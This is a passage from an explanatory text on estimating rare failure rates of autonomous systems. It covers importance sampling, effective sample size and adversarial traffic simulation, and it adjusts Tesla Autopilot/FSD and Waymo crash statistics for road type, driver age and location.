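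Zhao and colleagues object that this calculation ignores everything engineers know before the road test. A car may, for instance, have a simple safety subsystem that they have already verified. Suppose the engineers are willing to say only that they have confidence $\theta$ that the fatality rate is at most $\varepsilon$. The method then assumes the least favourable distribution of belief that fits this statement. After a run without fatalities, that distribution puts $\theta$ exactly at $\varepsilon$ and the rest just above the rate $b$ that the engineers want to rule out. Reaching confidence $c$ that the true rate is below $b$ takes about

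$$n=\frac{1}{b-\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{c}{1-c}-\ln\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\right)$$

fatality-free miles. If $\varepsilon$ is a hundredth of the human rate and the engineers are 90% confident of having achieved it, they need 69 million miles. If they are only 10% confident, they need 476 million, well above RAND's figure. The reply is fair, but being 90% sure that a car is a hundred times safer than a human driver is a lot to assume before testing it on the road.

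Bishop and colleagues make a more modest claim, about the chance of getting through a limited period without a mishap. If engineers start out 90% sure that the self-driving function has no dangerous design fault, a period without mishaps supports at least a 94% chance of no mishap over the next five times as much operation. As with Ariane 5, neither this result nor RAND's figure applies once the system's use changes. Zhao and colleagues also assume a constant failure probability per mile, and they acknowledge that changing road conditions may violate this assumption.

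### Drawing from a harder mix

For importance sampling, let $p(x)$ be the probability of episode $x$ when the agent is in use, and $f(x)$ the chance that the agent fails in it.

1. Choose a test distribution $q(x)$ that makes dangerous episodes more common than they are in use.
2. Draw $n$ episodes from $q$, run the agent in each, and record $c_i=1$ if it fails and $c_i=0$ if it doesn't.
3. Multiply each outcome by its likelihood ratio, $w_i=p(x_i)/q(x_i)$.
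4. Average the results: $\hat r=\frac1n\sum_i w_i c_i$.

As in reweighting by class, the test shares cancel, so the expected value of the estimate is the failure rate in use, $r=\sum_x p(x)\,f(x)$. The cancellation requires $q(x)$ to be above zero for every episode that can both occur in use and fail. This is slightly weaker than the overlap condition, because a tester could leave out episodes that cannot fail without biasing the estimate.

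Suppose a dangerous class of episodes makes up 10⁻⁴ of use, and the agent fails in one out of ten of them and never in the others. The true failure rate is then 10⁻⁵. In 10,000 episodes drawn from the mix in use, a tester would expect one dangerous episode and have a 90% chance of seeing no failure.

Now suppose the tester draws half of the 10,000 episodes from the dangerous class. About 500 fail. Each failure has a weight of 10⁻⁴/0.5, or 2 × 10⁻⁴, so the estimate is 500 × 2 × 10⁻⁴/10,000 = 10⁻⁵. Its relative standard error is about $1/\sqrt{500}$, or 4.5%. An ordinary test would need 50 million episodes to be as precise.

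People who test cars on public roads sometimes also change the mix of episodes, but without calculating weights. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a review of ways to shorten such tests, notes that the standard ISO 21448 allows testers to choose routes by how critical they are. The effect of this choice on the result is hard to quantify, and the review suggests importance sampling as a possible solution.

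### A wrong share that no test can reveal

In the example, the tester needed to know the dangerous class's share of use and took it to be 10⁻⁴. If the real share is 10⁻³, the true failure rate is 10⁻⁴, but the tester still reports 10⁻⁵, which is too low by a factor of ten, or slightly less if ordinary episodes also fail occasionally.

Running ten million test episodes would reduce the relative standard error to 0.14%, but the estimate would still be 10⁻⁵, which is wrong. The tester chose to make half the episodes dangerous, and the agent fails in a tenth of those, so the test results would be the same whatever share of episodes is dangerous in actual driving.

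Counting about 100 dangerous episodes in deployment would give their share to within about 10%. At a share of 10⁻⁴, this takes a million episodes, a tenth of what the ordinary test needed for the same precision. These episodes can come from recordings of human drivers instead of runs of the new agent, provided the agent's own driving doesn't affect how often dangerous episodes occur. The same count can then be used for every later version of the software.

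### Effective sample size

A reweighted estimate can also be unreliable when the shares are right. If a few episodes have much larger weights than the rest, they dominate the average, and the test contains less information than its size suggests. The effective sample size measures this loss:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} .$$

The effective number of episodes, $n_{\text{eff}}$, equals the actual number if all the weights are the same and approaches 1 if a single weight dominates. For a rare failure, the formula is most useful when applied to the failed episodes alone, because the others add nothing to the estimate. The relative standard error is then about $1/\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}$. The 500 failures in the example have equal weights, so their effective number is 500.

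The 5,000 ordinary test episodes each have a weight of 0.9999/0.5, or about 2, which is about 10,000 times the weight of a dangerous episode. If one ordinary episode fails, the estimate rises from 10⁻⁵ to 2.1 × 10⁻⁴. The tester has then seen 501 failures, but their effective number is 1.1.

Suppose ordinary episodes do fail, once in 100,000. The true failure rate is then 2 × 10⁻⁵. In about 95% of tests like this one, no ordinary episode fails, and the tester reports roughly half the true rate with a misleadingly small standard error. In the other 5%, an ordinary episode fails and the estimate is about ten times too high. These errors cancel on average, so the method is unbiased, but hardly any single test gives an estimate close to the true rate.

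The 4.5% error in the example therefore depends on the assumption that ordinary episodes are completely safe. By the bound for clean reactor tests, 5,000 ordinary episodes without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 6 × 10⁻⁴, 60 times the estimate. A tester who skews the mix needs good reasons to believe that the neglected episodes are safe.

### Learning where an agent fails from its weaker versions

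In an early application to reinforcement learning, *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind, 2018) tested two kinds of simulated agent. One drove a car around randomly generated tracks in the racing simulator TORCS and failed if it hit a wall. The other had to keep a humanoid body standing, starting from a random pose, and failed if it fell. The median humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. Ordinary testing would need more than 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, more than the agent's training had used.

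To choose dangerous starting situations, a tester needs a rough estimate of $f(x)$. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to predict it, but the finished agent failed too rarely to provide enough examples. They therefore used existing records from earlier in training, when the agent was weaker and failed often, which required no extra data collection. The prediction is useful if the finished agent still has trouble in the same situations as its weaker versions. If it fails in an entirely new way, the network's training data will contain no examples of that failure.

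They also worked out the best test distribution, which draws each starting situation in proportion to $p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$. The agent is a hundred times as likely to fail in a situation where it fails one time in ten as in one where it fails one time in 1,000, but the best test distribution increases the first situation's frequency by only ten times as much. The method draws a situation from the ordinary distribution and keeps it with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$, using the network's estimate of $f(x)$. Drawing and rejecting situations takes little compute because the agent runs only in those the method keeps.

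The table shows two uses of the network, finding a single failure and estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three in 95% of attempts.

| Task | Agent | Ordinary episodes | Episodes with the network | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find one failure | Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Find one failure | Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Estimate the rate | Driving | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
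| Estimate the rate | Humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

The 3,100-fold speed-up applies to finding failures, and the speed-up for estimating their rate is much smaller. To find a failure, the tester can concentrate on the worst situations, without knowing the mix of episodes the agent will meet in use or weighting the results to match it. To estimate the rate, the tester has to cover every way the agent can fail, including failures in situations that look safe. Zhao makes the same distinction between debug testing, which looks for faults to repair, and acceptance testing, which supports a claim about future use.

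Uesato and colleagues checked their estimates against ordinary tests of five million driving episodes and 20 million humanoid episodes. This is a strong check, though few developers would have the resources to repeat it. They also compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different stages of training. After 500,000 ordinary episodes, 36 had never failed, so the ordinary test couldn't rank those 36. The version selected using the method with the network was over three times as reliable as the one selected using the ordinary test.

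They acknowledge that their estimate will often be too low if the network underrates some dangerous situations. The network usually overrates danger, though, because it learned from weaker agents. They also suggest running an ordinary test alongside and using its result if it finds several failures. At worst, this doubles the amount of testing.

The simulator also defined the mix of episodes in use, so the likelihood ratios had no error from estimating each episode's share of that mix. For a car on a public road, someone has to estimate $p(x)$ from data.

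### Simulated traffic that sometimes attacks

*Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) takes $p(x)$ from recordings of human drivers in Michigan. In its simulator, every vehicle around the car under test makes one of 33 manoeuvres each second: a lane change to the left or right, or one of 31 rates of acceleration. Vehicles make each manoeuvre as often as real drivers did in a similar position, and the paper calls this the naturalistic driving environment. One test is a 400-metre drive along a simulated highway.

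Skewing all of these choices would make the weights useless. The likelihood ratio of a test is a product with one factor for each altered choice, and the variance of the estimate can grow exponentially with the number of factors. Feng and colleagues cite a lower limit for it,

$$\sigma^2\ge r^2\left(e^{D}-1\right),$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the test distribution is from the ideal one. Suppose each altered choice adds 0.1 to $D$. With ten altered choices, a relative standard error of 10% takes at least 172 tests. With 100, it takes at least 2.2 million.

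They therefore leave almost all the traffic alone. At critical moments, when a manoeuvre by a nearby vehicle could lead to a crash, they pick the single most threatening vehicle and draw its manoeuvre $u$ from

$$q(u)=\varepsilon\,p(u)+(1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{p(u)\,h(u)}{\sum_{u'}p(u')\,h(u')} ,$$

where $h(u)$ is the estimated chance that the manoeuvre causes a crash. The first term means that the vehicle still behaves normally with probability $\varepsilon$. This also keeps the weights under control, since $p(u)/q(u)$ can't exceed $1/\varepsilon$, or 2 if $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. The simulator altered about six manoeuvres per mile, so a typical 400-metre test had only one or two such factors.

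Two years later, Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to set the probability that the threatening vehicle attacks. Most moments in traffic don't affect whether a crash happens, so they discarded over 99% of the time steps and trained the network on the critical ones.

Both papers count the tests needed for the 90% confidence interval to extend no more than 30% on either side of the estimate. Ordinary simulation reaches this precision after about 30 crashes.

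| Year | Test | Ordinary tests | Skewed tests | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Highway, 400 m, first car model | 43.9 million | 87,400 | 500 times |
| 2021 | Highway, 400 m, second car model | 141 million | 23,200 | 6,000 times |
| 2023 | Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| 2023 | Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| 2023 | Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |

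The speed-ups are approximate. When Feng and colleagues repeated the 2021 tests ten times for each of three values of $\varepsilon$, the average number of skewed tests was between 114,000 and 185,000 for the first car model and between 2,270 and 9,400 for the second.

In the 2023 two-lane highway tests, the car crashed in 0.32% of the skewed tests, compared with 0.000016% of the ordinary ones. At that rate, the 91,000 skewed tests would contain about 290 crashes. Because those crashes had unequal weights, they were only as informative as about 30 equally weighted ones.

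To check the method, Feng and colleagues ran 234 million ordinary tests and 3.15 million skewed ones and compared the crash rates after weighting. The rates agreed within the precision of the tests, both in total and for each type of crash. At the reported rates, the ordinary tests contained only about 37 crashes and the skewed tests about 10,000. The agreement is decent evidence for the total rate but weaker evidence for each type of crash, because the ordinary tests contained few crashes of any one type.

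A low variance can mislead, as it did in one failed attempt by Feng and colleagues. They rewarded the network for reducing the variance of the estimate and at first let it generate its own training data. The resulting tests underestimated the crash rate. The network can't learn about a crash if it never tries the manoeuvre that would cause it, and it can also lower the apparent variance by avoiding crashes that would have large weights. They fixed this by collecting the training data with a separate rule that attacks with a constant probability of 1%.

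The researchers also tested a real car, a Lincoln MKZ, on two test tracks in Michigan. The other vehicles were virtual, and the car received their positions by radio. The estimates reached the required precision after 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other, about 100,000 times faster than with ordinary testing. To reach that precision in so few runs, at least one run in seven must have ended in a virtual crash. The researchers replaced the traffic model based on recorded driving with a simpler one, to keep the number of runs manageable for a university group. The results show that the method works with a physical car, but the crash rates apply only to the simplified traffic.

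### Does the simulated traffic match real roads?

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that the expected value is the same as in the naturalistic simulator. The estimates therefore depend on the simulator, just as the earlier example depended on the assumed share of 10⁻⁴. If real drivers made a dangerous manoeuvre ten times as often as the simulated ones, crashes caused by it could be ten times as common as predicted. Comparing skewed tests with ordinary ones wouldn't reveal this, because both use the same simulated drivers.

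The data for the 2021 simulator came from highway driving at 20 to 40 metres per second, on dry roads and in daylight, so rain and darkness have a share of zero. Feng and colleagues simulated about 20,000 kilometres of traffic and found that the distributions of speeds and gaps between vehicles closely matched the recordings. This check is necessary, but ordinary moments dominate these distributions, so a simulator could match them and still produce the wrong number of dangerous lane changes. Their first car model averaged one accident per 513,000 miles, which they note is similar to the average of one per 479,000 miles for human drivers on United States highways. However, the human figure is a national average, while the simulated car drove only in Michigan traffic on dry roads in daylight.

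Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, also tried to simulate dangerous moments accurately. In their example, simulated cars approaching a roundabout keep different distances from one another than real cars do, which makes the predicted crash rate too low. They trained their own model on roadside sensor data from a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, where they also had videos and police reports of actual crashes. In about 15,000 simulated hours, the model produced 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ crashes per kilometre, compared with 1.21 × 10⁻⁴ at the real roundabout.

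The match is weaker evidence than it looks because Yan and colleagues adjusted the model to fit the crash statistics. When two simulated vehicles are about to collide, a separate part of the program usually corrects their paths, and the researchers tuned how often it allows the collision. The model also reproduced the distributions of speeds, distances and yielding behaviour, which is better evidence because these were not part of the tuning.

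The crash rate at this roundabout is also about 100 times the American driver average, which Feng and colleagues give as 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ per mile. Vehicles can collide almost anywhere inside a roundabout, and this one has the fourth-highest crash rate in Michigan. A simulator that is accurate there can't be used to estimate the share of each kind of episode in a whole journey.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) describes a newer test of this kind. It acknowledges that dangerous events in a naturalistic simulator may not occur at their real-world rate, because the driving data contain so few of them. To correct for this, it gives each type of human error a base probability and adjusts these probabilities until the simulated frequencies of crash types fit the observed ones. The calculation assumes that crashes caused by an error increase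 in proportion to how often people make it. This holds only for small changes, so the procedure repeats the adjustment in steps.

This is a clear improvement on using the raw driving data, but a simulator that reproduces human crashes can still be wrong about an automated car. Suppose human drivers have two rear-end crashes per million kilometres, and that sudden braking and cutting in each lead to such a crash once in 1,000 occurrences. Together, the two errors must then occur 2,000 times per million kilometres, but the crash total doesn't determine how often each occurs. An automated car might crash only once in 10,000 cases of sudden braking but once in 100 cases of cutting in, so its crash rate would depend on that split.

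| Sudden braking per million km | Cutting in per million km | Human crashes | Automated car's crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,900 | 100 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 1,900 | 2 | 19 |

Both versions of the simulator fit the human record perfectly, yet their predictions for the automated car differ by a factor of 16. Studies of what causes crashes, which the 2026 paper uses, and counts of how often drivers cut in can both narrow the range of predictions.

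A more direct test would be to predict a particular automated car's crash rate in simulation and compare it with its fleet's crash rate on public roads. The second car model in the 2021 paper drove 1.54 million miles per accident. A fleet with that rate would have to drive about 154 million miles, with no changes to its software, to record 100 accidents.

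## Tesla's Autopilot crash rates adjusted for road type and driver age

Tesla's customers in the United States drive 154 million miles in about two days, so the company can measure crash rates on public roads without a simulator. But its customers decide where to switch driver assistance on, and the miles driven with it are a different mix from the miles driven without it.

### Two averages over different roads

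Autopilot steers, brakes and accelerates, while a human driver watches the road and has to be ready to take over. Since the third quarter of 2018, Tesla has published how many miles its cars cover per crash with and without Autopilot engaged. It counts any crash in which an airbag or another active restraint deploys, regardless of who caused the crash, and assigns it to Autopilot if the system was on in the five seconds before the crash. The reports don't give the number of crashes or the total mileage. For the third quarter of 2025, Collision Repair Mag's *Self Assessment* gives Tesla's figures as one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot and one per 993,000 miles without it, a ratio of 6.4.

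Drivers use Autopilot mostly on freeways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. Suppose cars have 1 crash per million miles on freeways and 3 on other roads, whether Autopilot is on or off. If 90% of Autopilot miles are on freeways, the Autopilot rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. If 50% of miles without Autopilot are on freeways, the rate without it is 2.0. Autopilot then appears to prevent 40% of crashes, although it makes no difference on either kind of road.

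Electrek (2025) raises this objection to Tesla's reports, but also treats a fall in miles per crash as confirmation that Autopilot became less safe in 2025. That comparison has the same weakness. If the freeway share of Autopilot miles fell from 90% to 80%, the rate in the example would rise from 1.2 to 1.4 even if the system had not changed.

### From 43% to 10%

In *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, Goodall (2023) tried to remove the effect of road type from the crash rates in eleven of Tesla's quarterly reports, covering July 2018 to March 2021. At that time, Tesla had a separate category for driving without Autopilot but with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking. Goodall compared Autopilot with this category because those features are on by default.

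Ordinary reweighting requires a crash rate for each kind of road, but Tesla published only the total. Goodall therefore worked backwards from two outside sources. He took the share of miles on each kind of road from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study of 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot, over 323,384 miles. In that study, 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more, which he treated as freeways. For miles with active safety features only, the share was 30%.

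The relative danger of the roads came from a project that recorded about 3,500 American drivers in their own cars between 2012 and 2014. After weighting by driver age, it had 386 crashes per 100 million miles on freeways and 776 elsewhere, counting severe crashes and those serious enough to report to the police. The ratio, $k$, is 2.01. If a published rate $r$ comes from driving with a freeway share $s$, the freeway rate is

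$$f=\frac{r}{s+(1-s)\,k},$$

and the rate on other roads is $kf$. Goodall then recombined the two at 28% freeway miles, the share in the recorded driving. The table works through the first quarter of 2021, in crashes per 100 million miles. The bottom row has his results, and the two rows above it follow from his inputs to within rounding.

| | Autopilot | Active safety features only |
|---|---|---|
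| Published rate | 23.9 | 48.8 |
| Freeway share | 93% | 30% |
| Implied freeway rate | 22.3 | 28.6 |
| Implied rate on other roads | 44.9 | 57.5 |
| Rate with 28% freeway miles | 38.6 | 49.5 |

Autopilot's crash rate was 51% lower before the adjustment and 22% lower after it. Averaged over all eleven quarters, the advantage fell from 43% to 10%. By quarter, the adjusted rate with Autopilot ranged from 32% lower in early 2020 to 9% higher in late 2019.

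### How much depends on the ratio

The remaining 10% is sensitive to $k$, and the right value of $k$ depends on which crashes one counts. Goodall couldn't match Tesla's definition exactly and chose the category that seemed closest. His source also has rates for severe crashes alone and for airbag deployments alone. Tesla's later *Article 39*, an online dashboard that supports the company's application for European approval of a newer system, gives separate rates by road type for airbag-level collisions of manually driven Teslas in 2025. The resulting ratios give very different answers when put into Goodall's calculation with his road shares and the average published advantage of 43%.

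| Crashes behind the ratio | Ratio of other roads to freeways | Adjusted Autopilot rate |
|---|---|---|
| Airbag deployments, 2012–2014 | 0.9 | 47% lower |
| Severe crashes, 2012–2014 | 1.8 | 15% lower |
| Severe and police-reportable (Goodall's choice) | 2.0 | 10% lower |
| Manually driven Teslas, 2025 | 3.5 | 34% higher |

The first row nominally matches Tesla's definition best, but it comes from only about nine crashes. The last row draws on more than 12,000 crashes of the right kind in the right make of car, although the cars are several years newer and Tesla sorts roads by function instead of speed limit. The last row is probably the better guide of the two, and it would mean that early Autopilot had no advantage. However, no single row is very reliable, because the road shares come from 28 cars.

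### Driver age

Driver age matters mainly when comparing Teslas with other cars. Goodall took Tesla owners' ages from a 2018 survey of 424 owners. About 48% were between 55 and 74, compared with 27% of licensed drivers in the United States. Fewer than 1% were under 25, compared with 12% of licensed drivers. In the recorded driving, drivers under 25 had about 1,400 crashes per 100 million miles, more than twice the average.

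Weighting each age group's crash rate by its share of American drivers, instead of its share of Tesla owners, raises Tesla's reported crash rates by about 11%. Goodall had no separate ages for people who use Autopilot, so this correction raises the rates with and without Autopilot by the same percentage and leaves the 10% difference between them unchanged. The correction doesn't account for any difference in Autopilot use between older and younger owners.

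### Differences that the adjustments leave in

Goodall lists several things he could not correct for. The MIT cars drove largely around Boston in early 2018, and drivers' habits may have changed since or differ elsewhere. Two freeways can carry different risks, for instance if one is congested. Some safety features don't work in rain or snow, so more of their miles are driven in good weather. He also chose not to compare Tesla's rates directly with national ones, because it was too unclear what counted as a crash in Tesla's reports.

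Adjusting for when drivers take over is harder. Goodall cites research showing that drivers often switch Autopilot off to change lanes or prepare for an exit, when crashes are more likely. Those miles then count as manual driving. Unlike the classes in the warehouse example, "miles with Autopilot on" is a class whose share depends on the system's own behaviour, so a system that handed every difficult moment back to the driver would have a very low crash rate.

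Tesla's five-second rule covers some of these cases. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, notes that the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, uses 30 seconds for its own crash reports, and argues that drivers can take much longer than five seconds to respond to an unexpected danger. If a driver takes over and crashes ten seconds later, Tesla counts the crash as manual. But a longer window would also include more crashes that the driver alone caused. Publishing the rate under both windows would at least show how much the choice affects it.

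### The figures Tesla revised

In January 2023, Tesla replaced its old categories with two, "using Autopilot technology" and "not using Autopilot technology", and revised its figures for earlier quarters. It said it had found double-counted events, crashes in which no restraint had deployed, and faulty mileage records. Goodall (2023) compared the two versions in *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates*. The revision lowered the crash rate with Autopilot by an average of only 3.6%, but changed the rate without Autopilot much more.

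For the first quarter of 2021, the old reports gave 48.8 crashes per 100 million miles with active safety features and 102.2 without them. The revised rate for all driving without Autopilot is 101.6, almost the same as the old rate without active safety features. A rate this high would make sense if most Teslas drove without these features, but automatic emergency braking turns on at the start of every drive. In a 2016 survey of cars at service departments, 93% of front crash prevention systems were on, and the survey included systems that remember their last setting.

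Goodall rules out the possibility that Tesla counted a mile as "with active safety features" only if every feature was running. One feature works only below 10 mph and another only above 40 mph, so the category would have been empty. Tesla may have used some other rule or left some data out, but he couldn't tell which from the published figures.

The only study that finds a clear advantage for Autopilot after adjusting for road type relies on Tesla's revised figures. In *Assessing the Impact of Driver Assistance Technology* (2024), Lennox, Scully and colleagues at the consultancy Exponent applied Goodall's method to Tesla's reports as they stood in May 2023. At the start of their trend lines, Autopilot's crash rate was about a fifth lower than the estimated freeway rate without it, and the gap widened over time. Both results were statistically significant. But for the first quarter of 2021,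 Goodall's road adjustment gives Autopilot an advantage of 22% with the old rates and 66% with the revised rates of 21.6 and 101.6. Until Tesla explains the revision, readers can conclude little about Autopilot from the significance test.

### Rates for four kinds of road

Like Autopilot, Tesla's newer system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, needs a driver's constant attention, but it also works on city streets. For FSD, Tesla publishes the breakdown by road type that Goodall had to infer. The *Article 39* dashboard divides roads into highways, arterials (main roads for through traffic), urban collectors (busier streets within a town) and local access roads. The table shows collisions per million miles in which an airbag or similar device deployed, in North America from January to October 2025. The manual figures are for Teslas with active safety features, and the last two rows are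 calculated from Tesla's counts.

| Road | Share of manual miles | Share of FSD miles | Manual rate | FSD rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 46% | 63% | 0.213 | 0.118 | 45% lower |
| Arterial | 10% | 11% | 0.459 | 0.144 | 69% lower |
| Urban collector | 33% | 22% | 0.760 | 0.383 | 50% lower |
| Local access | 11% | 4% | 0.999 | 0.597 | 40% lower |
| All, own mix | | | 0.507 | 0.200 | 61% lower |
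| All, manual mix | | | 0.507 | 0.262 | 48% lower |

Adjusting FSD and manual driving to the same mix of roads reduces FSD's advantage from 61% to 48%. This correction is much smaller than the one for Autopilot, because drivers use FSD on a mix of roads closer to that of manual driving. The result is also better evidence than anything in the Autopilot reports, because it doesn't depend on an assumed ratio and FSD has the lower crash rate on every kind of road.

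The highway share of FSD miles also changed over time, falling from 73% in early 2024 to 62% in October 2025, a shift that Tesla attributes to a major software release. If the mix of roads had stayed as it was in the first ten months of 2024, the overall FSD rate for 2025 would have been 0.185 instead of 0.200, so a single rate for all roads understates the improvement.

Tesla concedes that these figures don't control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and calls them observational associations. An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that difficult highway miles, in heavy rain or dense traffic, have six times the crash rate of easy ones, and make up 20% of manual miles but only 2% of FSD miles. Relative to easy miles, manual driving then has a crash rate of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.0 and FSD has 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 6 = 1.1, which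 is 45% lower, the same as the highway difference in the table. An imbalance this large seems unlikely to explain the whole difference, but a milder one could easily explain part of it. Koopman mentions reports that FSD switches off in sun glare, which is also dangerous for human drivers.

The cars may also differ. The FSD figures come only from vehicles with Tesla's Hardware 4 computer, while the manual group doesn't appear to be restricted this way and so probably includes many older cars. Comparing the same cars and drivers on the same roads in similar conditions would remove much of the doubt. For lane changes, Tesla already uses a narrower manual group, in which all the drivers have Hardware 4 cars with FSD enabled.

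### Tesla's case for its comparison

Tesla defends comparing FSD with its own manually driven cars as "the most direct and statistically valid comparison setup", because all the cars belong to one fleet and report crashes through the same system. This removes the differences in crash definitions that stopped Goodall from using national data, but the two sets of miles can still differ in road type and driver age.

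Tesla's marketing also makes a less defensible comparison, between FSD and an average American vehicle. Koopman points out that FSD drives 8.9 million highway miles per major collision. That is 5.9 times the national figure of 1.5 million, but only 1.8 times the 5 million for a manually driven Tesla with active safety features. Most of the larger ratio therefore comes from comparing new cars with a national fleet whose average age is over 12 years. He concludes that a fair comparison might or might not show FSD to be more dangerous than manual driving.

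He also doubts Tesla's split of the national rate into highway and non-highway driving, in which collisions are about three times as frequent off the highway. He cites government figures showing nearly twice as many deaths per mile on rural roads. Those figures aren't directly comparable with Tesla's, because a rural road may or may not be a highway and speed makes crashes deadlier. But Tesla's explanation of its method confirms that the split doesn't come from national data. The company calculated one national rate for all roads, then divided it using the ratio between highway and other collisions in its own manually driven fleet.

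Tesla considers that fleet large and widespread enough to be representative, but in the dashboard's figures for 2025, the ratio is 3.5 for manually driven Teslas with active safety features and 2.5 for the older ones without them. A different ratio would shift some of FSD's claimed advantage from one kind of road to the other, and a buyer who drives mostly in town would need to know which kind gains.

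## Waymo's human benchmark matched to where and when its cars drive

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities and divides their mileage among map cells of about 1.3 square kilometres each, rather than among four kinds of road as Tesla does. Waymo's researchers use these cells to reweight the crash rate of human drivers, and leave the fleet's observed rate unchanged.

### Reweighting the human drivers

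Let $q_j$ be the share of the fleet's miles in cell $j$, and $b_j$ the rate at which human drivers crash there. The matched benchmark is

$$B=\sum_j q_j\,b_j ,$$

the rate at which people would crash if they drove the fleet's miles.

Suppose human drivers have 2 injury crashes per million miles in a city's quiet districts and 8 in its centre, and drive 75% of their miles in the quiet districts. Their average is 3.5. A taxi fleet drives 80% of its miles in the centre, so its benchmark is the rate human drivers would have with that mix of miles, which is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8. If the fleet has 5 crashes per million miles, its rate is 43% higher than the city average but 26% lower than the benchmark.

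Reweighting the fleet's rate to the places where people drive would instead require a crash rate for the fleet in every cell, including those it has never entered. The matched benchmark requires human rates only in the cells where the fleet drives. People drive and crash in nearly all of those cells, so the overlap condition is easy to meet.

However, the result holds only for the fleet's own mix of driving. Suppose the taxis in the example have 2 crashes per million miles in the quiet districts, the same as human drivers, and 5.75 in the centre. A second company runs identical taxis but drives 75% of its miles in the quiet districts. Its rate is 2.9 against a benchmark of 3.5, which is 16% lower, while the first company can advertise a 26% improvement with the same cars.

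### From police reports to map cells

Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, built such a benchmark for the counties that contain San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. All five authors work for Waymo. They took 2022 crashes from the states' police records and kept only passenger vehicles on surface streets, because Waymo's taxis drove almost entirely on those streets.

The benchmark crash rate counts crashed vehicles because a fleet also counts each of its own cars that crashes. Waymo says that a crash in American police records involves 1.8 vehicles on average. Nationally, there are 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet with 2.5 crashed vehicles per million miles would look 32% worse than human drivers if compared with the national rate of crashes, and 24% better if compared with the rate of crashed vehicles.

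Chen and colleagues estimated human mileage by multiplying the average daily traffic on each stretch of road by its length, then scaling the results to match official totals for passenger vehicles on surface streets. They assigned the crashes and miles to map cells, splitting any road that crossed a cell boundary. Dividing crashes by miles in each cell gives $b_j$, and the positions of Waymo's cars give $q_j$. They left out the miles driven in cells without a human mileage figure, which were about 0.01% of the fleet's 21.9 million miles.

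Smaller cells would better separate busy streets from quiet ones, but Chen and colleagues chose fairly large ones because police sometimes record a crash in the wrong place and the traffic data lack detail on many minor roads. Two streets in the same cell can still have very different crash rates, as the aisles in the warehouse robot's "busy" class did.

The table shows how much the matching changed the human benchmark. Each range covers several outcomes, from any crash in the police records to fatal crashes.

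| County | Change in the human benchmark | Outcomes with a clear increase |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 10% to 47% higher | All except fatal crashes |
| Maricopa (Phoenix) | 12% to 20% higher | All except fatal crashes |
| Los Angeles | 7% lower to 34% higher | Police-reported, injury and airbag crashes |

The benchmark rose mostly because taxis go where passengers want to go. Waymo's miles were concentrated in commercial areas and on the routes between dense districts, while people drove more in residential areas. The largest correction raised the benchmark by 47%. A fleet whose crash rate was half the unmatched benchmark would be 66% below the corrected one.

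Crash rates also vary by hour and are generally higher late at night. Chen and colleagues could test this only in San Francisco, using 2016 mileage estimates that covered all kinds of road and vehicle. Matching the hours changed the human crash rate by between −2% and +16%, depending on the outcome. They couldn't match place and hour together because the traffic data give only an annual average for each road. Multiplying the two corrections could count the same effect twice if the places with the most crashes are also where the taxis drive at night. Waymo's published comparison therefore adjusts only for place.

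The correction also changes as a service grows. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues report that Waymo began in parts of San Francisco where people crashed less often than the county average. After the commercial launch, the cars moved into denser areas, and the matched human crash rate rose to more than 30% above that average. A fixed county benchmark would have made the cars look too safe relative to human drivers at first, and not safe enough later.

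### The record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company uses Chen and colleagues' method to compare its cars with people driving on the same kinds of street. The table shows how many crashes injured someone per million miles, whoever was at fault.

| City | Waymo's miles (millions) | Matched human rate | Waymo's rate | Difference |
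|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 1.95 | 0.56 | 71% lower |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 6.71 | 0.67 | 90% lower |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 2.49 | 0.86 | 65% lower |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.25 | 0.52 | 84% lower |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 6.44 | 0.81 | 87% lower |
| All | 271.3 | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% lower |

Crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle were also 82% less frequent, and crashes with a serious or fatal injury were 95% less frequent. The 95% figure is based on three crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately because it has too few miles for a statistical test.

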